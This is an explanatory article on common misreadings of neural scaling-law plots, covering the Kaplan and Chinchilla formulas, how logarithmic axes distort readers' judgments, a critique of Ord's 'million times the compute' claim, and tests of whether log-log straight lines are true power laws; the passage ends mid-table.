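# Common misreadings of scaling-law plots and claims

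## What a scaling law says and how it is plotted

A neural scaling law is a curve that relates a neural network's error to the resources spent on training it. The curve is fitted to the results of many training runs. For language models, the error is usually measured by the loss, and the resources are model size, amount of text and amount of computing. Researchers found that the loss falls smoothly as these grow, over a very wide range, so cheap, small runs give a usable forecast of an expensive, large one. Developers rely on the curves to plan training, while other people read the same plots as evidence about where AI is heading. The name "scaling law" now covers several kinds of chart that have little in common beyond an upward or downward trend.

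### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its dataset of 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these penalties over a body of text, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and a lower loss is better. A model that assigned equal probability to every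 token in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. Some charts show perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.94 nats is a perplexity of about 7, the same uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

Three inputs matter. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of tokens the model trains on. C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The three are tied together by a shortcut:

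C ≈ 6ND

Running one token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition for each of its N parameters, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, 4N, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared this estimate with a full count for six models and found the two within 10 percent of each other. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling papers, points out that the estimate is less accurate for models that read very long inputs, because the computation per token also grows with the length of the input.

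### The power law of 2020

Kaplan and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers (the network design behind most large language models) with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the loss followed a power law in each of the three inputs, as long as the other two were not the bottleneck. For compute, the law is

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a fitted constant. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = 0.050 log C₀ − 0.050 log C, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent, 0.050, is the steepness of that line. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. The exponents for parameters and data were 0.076 and 0.095, so doubling the parameters alone, with ample text, cut the loss by about 5 percent.

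C₀ is the compute at which the formula would give a loss of exactly 1 nat, far beyond any run in the study. Its value has no fundamental meaning because, as Kaplan and colleagues warned, it depends on the vocabulary and on how the tokenizer splits the text. The compute law also assumes the best model size for each compute budget.

These exponents are small, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, attributes the 2020 paper's influence to the range over which the lines stayed straight, because a long straight line lets researchers make forecasts for models they haven't yet trained. The compute trend covered eight orders of magnitude, a factor of a hundred million.

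The formula wrongly predicts that loss approaches zero as compute grows. No model can achieve this, because human text is not entirely predictable. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" states that the trend must flatten eventually, but reports no sign of flattening in its data.

### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later a team at DeepMind put a floor into the equation. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the smallest with 70 million parameters and the largest with just over 16 billion. Each run used between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. To the results they fitted

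L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. People call this the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built to test its conclusions.

E is the irreducible loss, which the formula approaches as N and D grow without limit. The team interpreted it as an estimate of the entropy of natural text, an interpretation that needs separate scrutiny. The second term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having a finite model, since even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. The third, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. N and D appear in separate terms, so changing one leaves the other's term unchanged, whereas they interact in the joint formula of 2020.

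Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, and dividing 406.4 by that gives 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, and dividing 410.7 by that gives 0.163. Adding both terms to the floor gives a predicted loss of 1.94 nats. The first row below shows this calculation, and the other two rows are for comparison.

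| Model and constants | Floor E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, published constants | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Gopher, published constants | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla, constants refitted in 2024 | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

So the floor makes up about 87 percent of Chinchilla's predicted loss. The shortage of data adds a little over 8 percent, and the shortage of parameters adds a little over 4 percent. The reducible loss, which is the part that scaling can still remove, is a quarter of a nat.

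### The question behind the formula

Gopher, in the second row, was DeepMind's earlier model. It used roughly the same compute as Chinchilla, but had four times as many parameters (280 billion) and trained on about a fifth as many tokens (300 billion). By the formula, the extra parameters lowered Gopher's loss by 0.03 nats relative to Chinchilla's, and the smaller amount of text raised it by 0.09.

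The study was about that trade. A laboratory often knows its compute budget, C, in advance, because it has a certain number of chips for a certain number of weeks. It can usually do only one run at full size, so it needs to choose the N and D that give the lowest loss for that C. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) still describes the allocation of compute between model and data as the core of the subject.

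The formula turns the question into a short calculation. With C fixed, and C ≈ 6ND, a 1 percent larger model must make do with about 1 percent less text. At the best split, the gain from the one exactly cancels the loss from the other, which happens when

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

It follows that the best N grows as C raised to the power β/(α + β), which is a little under one half. Hoffmann's team also estimated this exponent in two ways that do not use the formula, and got 0.50 and 0.49. They therefore advised doubling the training text whenever the model size doubles, replacing the 2020 advice to put most new compute into model size. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

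Yet Chinchilla is not optimal under its own published formula. Its size term is 0.34 × 0.083 = 0.028 and its data term is 0.28 × 0.163 = 0.046, but the two should be equal. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noted in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, both terms are about 0.028 and the best ratio is again near 20 tokens per parameter.

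Reading data off a picture is imprecise, but the original team confirmed the diagnosis. Its fitting routine had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print added to the error. In the table, the refit changes Chinchilla's total loss by less than 2 percent but cuts the reducible part by more than a third, because the data constrain the total much more tightly than its parts.

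### The recipe

All these constants are specific to a recipe, which is everything in the study apart from scale: the architecture, the mix of training text, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the schedule and the rules for tuning. Hoffmann's runs used one mixture of text, with 45 percent from a collection of web pages and 30 percent from books.

Holding a recipe fixed often means following the same rule in every run, even though the resulting settings differ. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, has to fall during a run, and a good schedule for doing this depends on the run's length. The Chinchilla study therefore matched the length of the schedule to the length of each run. Results were clearly worse when the schedule extended more than 25 percent past the end of training.

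Some scaling-law findings hold up better than others when the data or training procedure changes. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their work on a different web collection and on computer code, they found exponents for the best model size of 0.50 and 0.53, close to the original. We have no reason to expect the loss itself to stay as close, since code and prose are not equally predictable. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) observe that a new kind of text or training procedure can change both the floor and the slope, and they apply an exponent only to the model family and range in which it was measured. Readers often lack the information they need to respect these limits. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 40 described the training setup and 19 provided the analysis code.

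### What people do with the fits in 2026

The constants published in 2020 and 2022 describe old data, old tokenizers and models far smaller than current ones, so there is no reason to expect them to predict the loss of a model trained in 2026. The method is still in daily use. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) sets out the routine, in which a team trains a series of small models under its own recipe, fits a curve and uses it to predict the loss of a much larger run before committing the compute. The usual equation now combines the two original ones. *Universal scaling law* (2026) gives it as a floor plus a single power of compute, with the number of tokens per parameter held constant.

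Training practice now differs from the Chinchilla setting in two ways. The 2022 law assumes that the model sees each token once, but good text is now scarce enough that many runs repeat it several times, and newer formulas add terms for repetition. Developers also have a reason to train a smaller model for longer than is compute-optimal, because it is cheaper to run for users. Besiroglu and colleagues consider the three-term formula the most useful of the Chinchilla results because it gives a loss for any pair of N and D, including pairs far from the compute-optimal split.

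The fits now have a public role too. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's pretraining losses and proposed loss as a common yardstick for safety standards across companies. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 paper and is now at Anthropic, responded with Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He adds that it leaves out the second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

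### Four charts under one name

The charts in the founding papers show loss on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis, with all points coming from a single recipe. A current example is *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) from Magic, a company that builds coding models. It shows a curve fitted to Magic's own runs, with a dashed section projecting beyond the largest run. The vertical axis is in bits per byte of text because different tokenizers split text into different numbers of tokens, so loss per token would not be comparable between developers. Rival models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and NVIDIA appear as single dots, and the curve does not describe them because each was trained with its own recipe.

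Another kind of chart plots the test scores of many developers' models against the compute used to train each one. Unlike the models on a scaling-law curve, these models don't share a common recipe. For example, Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same compute, so they would appear at almost the same place on the horizontal axis, but Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. A line drawn through such a scatter plot averages over differences in size, data and method that the first kind of chart is designed to exclude.

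Other charts have the date on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis may be a test score, the difficulty of the tasks a model can do or, as in the figures OpenAI released, the loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight segments to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date. The loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The chart does not show compute. Bigger budgets, better methods, better data and decisions about when to release a model all affect the slope, and we cannot tell from the slope alone how much each contributed.

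Charts of test-time compute describe a model that has already been trained, so N, D and the training compute are fixed. The horizontal axis shows the compute used to answer, either through longer reasoning or through many attempts at the same problem, and the vertical axis shows a score. For repeated attempts, Zhao and Ren split the score into two questions: whether any attempt is correct, which researchers call coverage, and whether the selection procedure picks a correct one. Neither quantity appears in the 2020 and 2022 formulas.

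## What logarithmic axes do to a reader's sense of progress

Equal distances on an ordinary axis represent equal additions (10, 20, 30), while on a logarithmic axis they represent equal multiplications (10, 100, 1,000). Most charts of AI scaling use a logarithmic axis for compute, and the founding charts also use one for loss. The choice of axis changes the shape of a curve but not the data, and experiments show that even scientists often misread charts with logarithmic axes.

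### Which relation is straight on which chart

A relation between an input x and an output y is linear if adding a fixed amount to x adds a fixed amount to y. It is exponential if adding to x multiplies y, logarithmic if multiplying x adds to y, and a power law if multiplying x multiplies y. The table gives an example of each, with x doubling from one column to the next.

| Relation | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 4 | x = 8 | x = 16 | Straight on |
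|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, y = 5x | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | ordinary axes |
| Exponential, y = 2^x | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | log-y |
| Logarithmic, y = 20 + 10 log₂ x | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | log-x |
| Power law, y = 100 / x^0.5 | 100 | 71 | 50 | 35 | 25 | log-log |

Taking logs of the exponential y = 2^x gives log y = x log 2, so it plots as a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. The logarithmic relation is already linear in log x, so only the horizontal axis has to be logarithmic. For the power law y = 100x^(−0.5), log y = log 100 − 0.5 log x, so both axes have to be logarithmic.

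On any other chart, the same numbers form a curve. With ordinary axes, the exponential stays low and then rises steeply, the power law falls steeply and then levels off, and the logarithmic curve rises quickly and then flattens. On log-log axes, the exponential still bends upward because it eventually outgrows every power law. On a log-x chart, the power law falls by less with each doubling of x (29, 21, 15, then 10), and even the linear relation looks exponential.

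### What a straight line leaves out

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which appears as a straight line when the count is plotted on a logarithmic y-axis against years. Forty years of this is twenty doublings, or growth by a factor of about a million. Every two-year step on the line has the same height, yet the last one adds as many transistors as all the earlier ones combined. A reader who mistakes the line for linear growth will badly underestimate the increase. *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data* (Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas, 2024) gives a similar example, plotting forty years of hard-drive capacity on both logarithmic and linear axes. The labels on the logarithmic axis start at 0.01, while the linear axis has to reach 60,000, so the early drives on it are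 indistinguishable from zero.

A straight line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis can hide how fast the cost of progress is rising. Suppose a test score rises by ten points each time compute grows tenfold. The line climbs evenly, but if the first ten-point gain costs $1 million, the fifth costs $10 billion. OpenAI's charts for its o1 reasoning model have this form. The line correctly shows that each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, but a reader who reads each tick mark as the same added amount of compute will miss the rising cost.

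A logarithmic x-axis can also make shrinking returns look as if they are accelerating. In *An Illusion of Emergence, Part 2*, published in Mind Matters, the economist Gary Smith responds to claims that language models suddenly acquire abilities at a certain size. He made up a curve for a model's accuracy in which each extra parameter helps less than the one before. The curve visibly flattens when parameters are on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis accuracy seems to take off past 10 billion parameters. This happens because a log-x chart straightens only logarithmic relations, so anything that rises faster than a logarithm bends upward. For example, the square root of x has diminishing returns everywhere, but it rises from 1 to 10 to 100 as x goes from 1 to 100 to 10,000, and those x values are equally spaced on a logarithmic axis.

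On log-log axes, the exponent sets the slope, but a reader can judge the exponent from the line's angle only if a factor of ten takes up the same length on both axes, which it rarely does. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, makes this criticism of the graphs in the 2020 scaling paper, whose axes are set so that each line runs from corner to corner. With equal spacing, a line with the 2020 compute exponent of 0.050 would drop one centimetre for every twenty across, a tilt of about three degrees. Over eight orders of magnitude of compute, the loss falls by a factor of only 2.5, so a square graph fitted to the data stretches the vertical axis twentyfold and turns the line into a 45-degree diagonal. An exponent of 0.5 would cut the loss by a factor of 10,000 over the same range and produce the same diagonal.

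### Experiments on reading logarithmic scales

Working scientists make these mistakes too. For *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (2018), Menge, MacPherson and colleagues surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America. These readers regularly see logarithmic axes, which appeared in 22 percent of the papers in the journal *Ecology* in 2015. The survey drew 988 responses, 623 of them complete. Each person saw graphs with either ordinary or log-log axes, chosen at random. On the overall measure, 93 percent read the graphs correctly with ordinary axes, compared with 56 percent with log-log axes. On one item, the figures were 86 and 9 percent.

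*Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2017), a conference report from the year before, broke the errors down by question, with somewhat different figures. Its graphs showed numbers of rabbits and chipmunks at increasing distances from the edge of a habitat. Nearly everyone could tell on either scale whether a population was rising or falling. When asked whether the change was accelerating, constant or decelerating, 91 percent were right on the ordinary scale and 30 percent on the logarithmic one, about what guessing among three answers would give. Readers of a scaling plot have to answer the same question to notice diminishing returns. Duncan Menge adds in *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, a blog post about the survey, that people's confidence with logarithms was unrelated to how well they understood them. A journal rejected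 an early version of the paper partly because a referee had misread its logarithmic axes.

In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 US residents a graph of the country's cumulative COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. They randomly assigned 1,087 people to a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis and 987 to one with a linear axis. Asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April, 84 percent of the linear group and 41 percent of the logarithmic group answered correctly. On a similar question about an invented infection, the figures were roughly 92 and 10 percent, according to the team's regression. The team's post about the study, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), reports that both groups were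 about equally confident in their answers.

The same people also forecast the death toll a week ahead. Those who saw the logarithmic graph guessed 71,250 on average, and those who saw the ordinary one guessed 63,429. The actual number was 54,256. The logarithmic group expected more deaths but was less worried about the health crisis. The researchers suggest that the flattening curve reassured this group, while the large numbers at the top of the axis raised its guesses.

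Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, found that growth looks smaller to people on logarithmic axes. In one study, 265 online participants rated the growth of COVID-19 cases at 5.3 out of 7 on ordinary axes and 4.5 on logarithmic ones, and the danger at 5.9 and 5.7. Larger studies, with 891 and 739 participants, also found lower ratings on logarithmic axes. A video of under two minutes explaining the scale reduced the difference but did not remove it. Their evidence on forecasting is weaker. In two studies, with 266 and 403 people, their preregistered analysis found no significant difference in accuracy. They then changed how they handled extreme answers, because they thought the planned analysis had left in obvious outliers, and found larger errors on the logarithmic scale.

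Other studies found no effect, or the reverse. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020. Support for confinement and guesses about when work would resume were the same whether people saw a linear graph, a logarithmic one or none. More than half gave confinement the maximum score, which left little room for a graph to change anything, and the survey did not test comprehension. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. People underestimated the growth on both scales, but by less on the logarithmic one, where guesses were close to correct for the slowest-growing epidemic. The volunteers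 had been briefed on logarithmic scales first.

The kind of task explains much of the disagreement. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), 95 students at two universities in Vilnius answered questions about invented case counts in three countries. They described the graph more accurately with ordinary axes. For example, 95 percent could tell in which of two periods daily cases had risen more, against 42 percent with a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic scale was better for predicting which of two countries a third would come to resemble, with 96 percent correct against 60 percent. One common error was to read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as 500, when it is a little over 300. Before any instruction, computer science students did no better than language students. After two slides of explanation, the computer scientists' accuracy on the halfway-point question rose from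 35 to 89 percent, while the language students' rose only from 50 to 58.

Robinson's 2022 dissertation, *Human perception of exponentially increasing data displayed on a log scale*, which includes three experiments, also found that people extended fast-growing trends more accurately on a logarithmic scale but estimated large values less accurately.

None of these experiments used a chart about AI. The epidemic studies all put the logarithm on the vertical axis, and Menge's team left out charts with a single logarithmic axis to keep its survey manageable. The log-log result for ecologists is therefore the closest match to a scaling-law plot, and there is no direct evidence here on charts of test scores with a logarithmic horizontal axis. Still, people across the studies repeatedly treated multiplication as addition, and that error is not specific to ecology or epidemics. It is reasonable to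 expect people to extend a scaling line correctly but misjudge how much more compute or data the extension requires.

### The Scaling Paradox

Ord's essay is about how much more compute it takes to reduce the loss. It begins from the 2020 law, in which the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050. To halve the loss, compute has to grow by a factor k such that k^−0.050 = 1/2, which gives k = 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or 1,048,576. This matches the published graph, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold.

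To make the relation more intuitive, Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. The compute needed then grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th and the amount of data as the 11th. Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as a fixed power of its size, but in practice that power is rarely above 3. Ord concludes that the straight lines are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

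Ord thinks the 2022 Chinchilla study makes matters worse, because its curve of loss against compute flattens slightly on log-log axes as compute grows, so improvement takes more compute than any power law would imply. The Forethought essay also acknowledges that progress over time has been impressive, even if progress per unit of compute has not, and that a small improvement in loss may be worth a great deal of money.

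In a May 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, published as *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord said that developers need a million times as much compute each time they want to halve "the amount of this error that's remaining".

### Testing the million

The arithmetic is correct for the 2020 formula, but that formula has no floor, so it implies that more compute could remove all of the loss. Half of Chinchilla's predicted loss is below 1 nat, far under the floor in either version of the Chinchilla formula. Under that formula, no amount of compute would halve the total loss, so a millionfold increase would not be enough. More compute can repeatedly halve only the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor.

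The price of that follows from the formula in a few lines. Since the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), the size term A/N^α shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The number of tokens D grows as C^(α/(α+β)), so the data term B/D^β shrinks at the same rate. The whole reducible loss is then a power law in compute:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, reducible loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.154, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times the compute. The refitted values, 0.348 and 0.366, give an exponent of 0.178 and a factor of about 49. The next table applies the refit to a run that starts at Chinchilla's compute and keeps the best split between parameters and data.

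| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.97 |
| 49 | 0.08 | 1.90 |
| 2,400 | 0.04 | 1.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.83 |

A millionfold increase in compute divides the reducible loss by about 12 with the refitted constants and by about 8 with the published ones, compared with 2 under Ord's rule. It lowers the total loss by only 7 percent. These figures are extrapolated from models of at most about 16 billion parameters, all trained with one recipe. The second row already represents about 3 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than Ord's figure for GPT-4, so the rows below it show what the formula implies and are not a forecast for any real model.

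The floor also accounts for the bend that Ord noticed in the Chinchilla curve. On log-log axes, a power law plus a constant flattens as the constant takes up more of the total. At Chinchilla's scale the reducible part is about 8 percent of the loss, so the slope of the total is only about 8 percent of 0.178, or 0.014, which is shallower than the 2020 slope of 0.050. Subtracting the floor restores a straight line with a slope of 0.178. So the bend shows that the total is approaching its limit, not that the reducible part has become harder to remove than a power law predicts.

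Ord says that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute, and he told Wiblin that the loss changed little for such an increase. Under the 2020 law, 70 times the compute lowers the total loss by 19 percent. Under either set of Chinchilla constants, it roughly halves the reducible loss. These figures are only a rough guide, because the real models had different recipes and GPT-3 was far from the best split of compute between model size and training data. Still, a step that people experienced as a large improvement may also have been a sizeable one in the loss.

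The factor of 50 to 90 depends on the floor, which nobody observes directly. Raising the floor, E, from 1.69 to 1.82 shrinks the reducible loss and makes it fall faster, which is why the refit gives the lower factor. An error of a tenth of a nat in E hardly affects a prediction of the next model's total loss, but it is more than half of Chinchilla's reducible loss under the refit. The exponent of 0.050 is the extreme case, because the 2020 formula effectively sets the floor at zero.

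Halving is also an odd way to measure progress in loss, because loss is itself a logarithm. When loss falls from 6 nats to 3, perplexity falls from about 403 to about 20. The millionfold increase in compute that halved the loss in Ord's example therefore cut perplexity by a factor of about 20. Neither measure is more correct, so whether returns look good or bad depends partly on which one is used.

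Much of Ord's argument still holds. Returns to compute do diminish steeply. Each halving of the reducible loss multiplies the compute needed by another 50 to 90, so three in a row take between about 100,000 and 750,000 times the starting compute, and each halving removes half as many nats as the one before. In Ord's terms, the compute needed grows as the 5.6th to 6.5th power of the improvement. That is much gentler than the 20th power but still about twice the power of 3 that Ord gives as the usual upper end. The criticism of cropped axes also holds, but the claim that halving the remaining error takes a million times the compute does not.

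### The case for logarithmic axes

Developers increase compute by multiples. Ord cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the compute behind leading models was growing about fourfold a year. Someone choosing the next training run compares multiples of the current budget, such as 10 times and 30 times, and on a logarithmic axis a given multiple covers the same distance from any starting point. Smith criticises log-x charts, but he calls both versions of his own graph sensible and notes that the logarithmic one shows the effect of percentage changes in size.

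An ordinary axis would also make most of the data nearly invisible. If the 2020 compute trend were plotted on an ordinary axis ten centimetres wide, the first millimetre would contain every run with less than a hundredth of the largest budget, which covers six of the trend's eight orders of magnitude. *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) tested 132 people on several ways of displaying values that differ this widely. Their readings from the ordinary scale were so consistently inaccurate that the researchers left it out of their pairwise comparisons of accuracy.

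Logarithmic axes can make a change in a trend easier to see. As Sevi and colleagues explain for epidemics, steady exponential growth is a straight line on a log-y chart, so a bend means that the growth rate has changed. Similarly, a power law is a straight line on log-log axes, so a bend means that the data no longer follow the same power law. On ordinary axes, a steady power law and one that is starting to fail are both curves, and few people could tell them apart by eye.

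Drawing the curve on ordinary axes can mislead as well. Ord redrew the 2020 law with accuracy along the bottom and the required compute up the side, and the curve rises so steeply that it looks like a wall. The wall's position depends on where the chart ends. If the chart ended at half the accuracy, with the vertical axis rescaled to fit, a 20th-power curve would look the same, with its wall at the new right-hand edge. Researchers in 2020 and in 2026 could each draw this chart and conclude that further progress was about to require an impossible amount of compute.

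Romano and colleagues advise the media to use linear axes, or at least to show both linear and logarithmic versions. On scaling charts, linear axes squash most of the runs together, so it helps more to label the ticks of a logarithmic axis with actual quantities and to state in words how much the loss falls for a given increase in scale. Calling Bullshit's *Logarithmic scales* warns against the common practice of labelling an axis with the logarithms themselves, since anyone who overlooks the word "log" in the title will get the scale completely wrong. A sentence such as "ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third" gives both factors, so readers can understand it however the axes are drawn.

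## Whether a straight line on log-log axes is a law

A power law is a straight line on log-log axes, but many other curves also look straight there over a few orders of magnitude. Mistaking one of them for a power law has little effect on predictions within the range of the data, but a large effect on predictions made by extending the line a thousandfold.

### Why so many curves look straight

On log-log axes, the slope of a curve at any point is the percentage change in y for a 1 percent change in x. A power law has the same slope everywhere, while the slope of other smooth curves changes, often too gradually to see, especially when y varies as little as loss does.

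The table shows three invented loss curves. All start at 4 nats and fall to 3.18 nats when compute grows a hundredfold. The first is a pure power law with an exponent of 0.05. The second is logarithmic and falls by 0.41 nats with each tenfold increase in compute. The third is a power law with an exponent of 0.10 on top of a floor of 1.8 nats.

| Compute | Power law, no floor | Logarithmic | Power law plus floor |
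|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 3.59 | 3.54 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 2.35 | 2.66 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.59 | 0.71 | 2.14 |

Up to the hundredfold mark, the curves stay within about 1.5 percent of each other. A straight line fitted to five evenly spaced points on the third curve has an R² (the share of variation explained by the fit) of 0.999, even though the curve is not straight. In the last row, the highest loss is three times the lowest. The logarithmic curve would eventually fall below zero, which is impossible for a loss.

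### The tests of 2009

*Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) gives the standard warning against inferring a power law from a straight line on log-log axes. It covers distributions, such as how many cities have a given population or how many words occur a given number of times. Researchers often plotted a histogram on log-log axes, fitted a line by least squares and read off the exponent. The paper shows that this method gives biased exponents, and that a high R² is weak evidence for a power law because other distributions produce one too.

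Their replacement starts by estimating the exponent by maximum likelihood, along with the smallest value at which the power law begins to hold. The second step generates many artificial datasets from the fitted law and measures how far each one differs from its own fit. If fewer than 10 percent differ by as much as the real data do, the test rejects the power law. The last step compares the power law with alternatives such as the exponential and the lognormal (a distribution whose logarithm follows a bell curve). Of 24 datasets that others had described as power laws, seven failed the second step. The lognormal was often very hard to tell apart from a power law, and the evidence for a power law was fully convincing only for the word counts from the novel *Moby-Dick*.

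Some of these methods do not apply to loss curves. The maximum-likelihood formula assumes independent draws from a distribution, but in a scaling study researchers choose the values of x and measure the loss at each. A loss curve also lacks the ragged tail of a histogram, where each bin holds one or two observations. Least squares on the logarithms is reasonable for a loss curve without a floor if the percentage errors are similar across runs. Unlike the tail of a distribution, whose probabilities must add up to 1, a loss curve can level off at a positive constant, which is an extra unknown to estimate.

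The general advice still applies to scaling laws. A straight line and a high R² are not enough to establish a law. Researchers should state where the claimed law begins, instead of quietly dropping the small models that do not fit, and should test it against specific alternatives. They also have less data than Clauset's team usually had, since a set of training runs often contains only a few dozen points.

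### How a floor bends the line

The floor that bends the Chinchilla curve has the same effect on any power law in compute:

L = E + K / C^γ

The steepness of the total loss on log-log axes is then

γ × (L − E) / L

which is the true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. In the third invented curve, that share falls from 55 percent at the start to 43 percent at the hundredfold mark and 16 percent in the last row. The apparent exponent therefore drops from 0.056 to 0.044 and then to 0.016, while the true exponent remains 0.10. A reader may mistake this bend for failing scaling, or draw a straight line through the early points and expect the loss to keep falling along it.

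Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted loss against model size for six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving the floor out of the fit changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and raised the mean squared error almost tenfold. They warn that this omission can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. The gap between the compute exponents of the 2020 and Chinchilla laws is even larger, and Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute part of it to how the two teams counted parameters.

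*A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* points out that the 2020 law and the Chinchilla law give similar losses over a certain range and then diverge. It writes the 2020 law as 26.387 / C^0.05, with C in FLOP. The loss predicted by this formula falls to 1.69 nats, the floor of the published Chinchilla formula, at about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, only a quarter more than Chinchilla's training compute. The two teams used different text and tokenizers, so their losses are not strictly comparable, but the example shows how soon a missing floor can matter.

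Subtracting the floor, E, restores a straight line only if the value of E is very accurate. Barkeshli and colleagues caution that researchers often can get such a value only by fitting the whole curve first. A floor set too high makes the plotted line bend downward, and one set too low makes it flatten. If researchers choose the floor that gives the straightest line, the line's straightness is not independent evidence of a power law.

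### Power laws against exponentials

Barkeshli's team also tested the power law against an alternative, using training data of increasing complexity. The simplest data were random walks on a network of 8,192 nodes joined at random by about 50,000 links. Each node was a token, and a small two-layer transformer predicted the next node from the earlier ones. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law. The more complex data included a language in which each token depends only on the one before it, text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and real web text.

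For each kind of data, the team fitted the loss with a floor plus a power law and with a floor plus an exponential (a + b·e^(−cx)). Both formulas have three adjustable constants, so neither is more flexible. The table shows the exponential's mean squared error divided by the power law's.

| Training data | Loss against tokens | Loss against parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the network | 24 | 7 |
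| Language of token pairs | 392 | 56 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 60 | 22 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 24 | 11 |
| Real web text | 53 | 11 |

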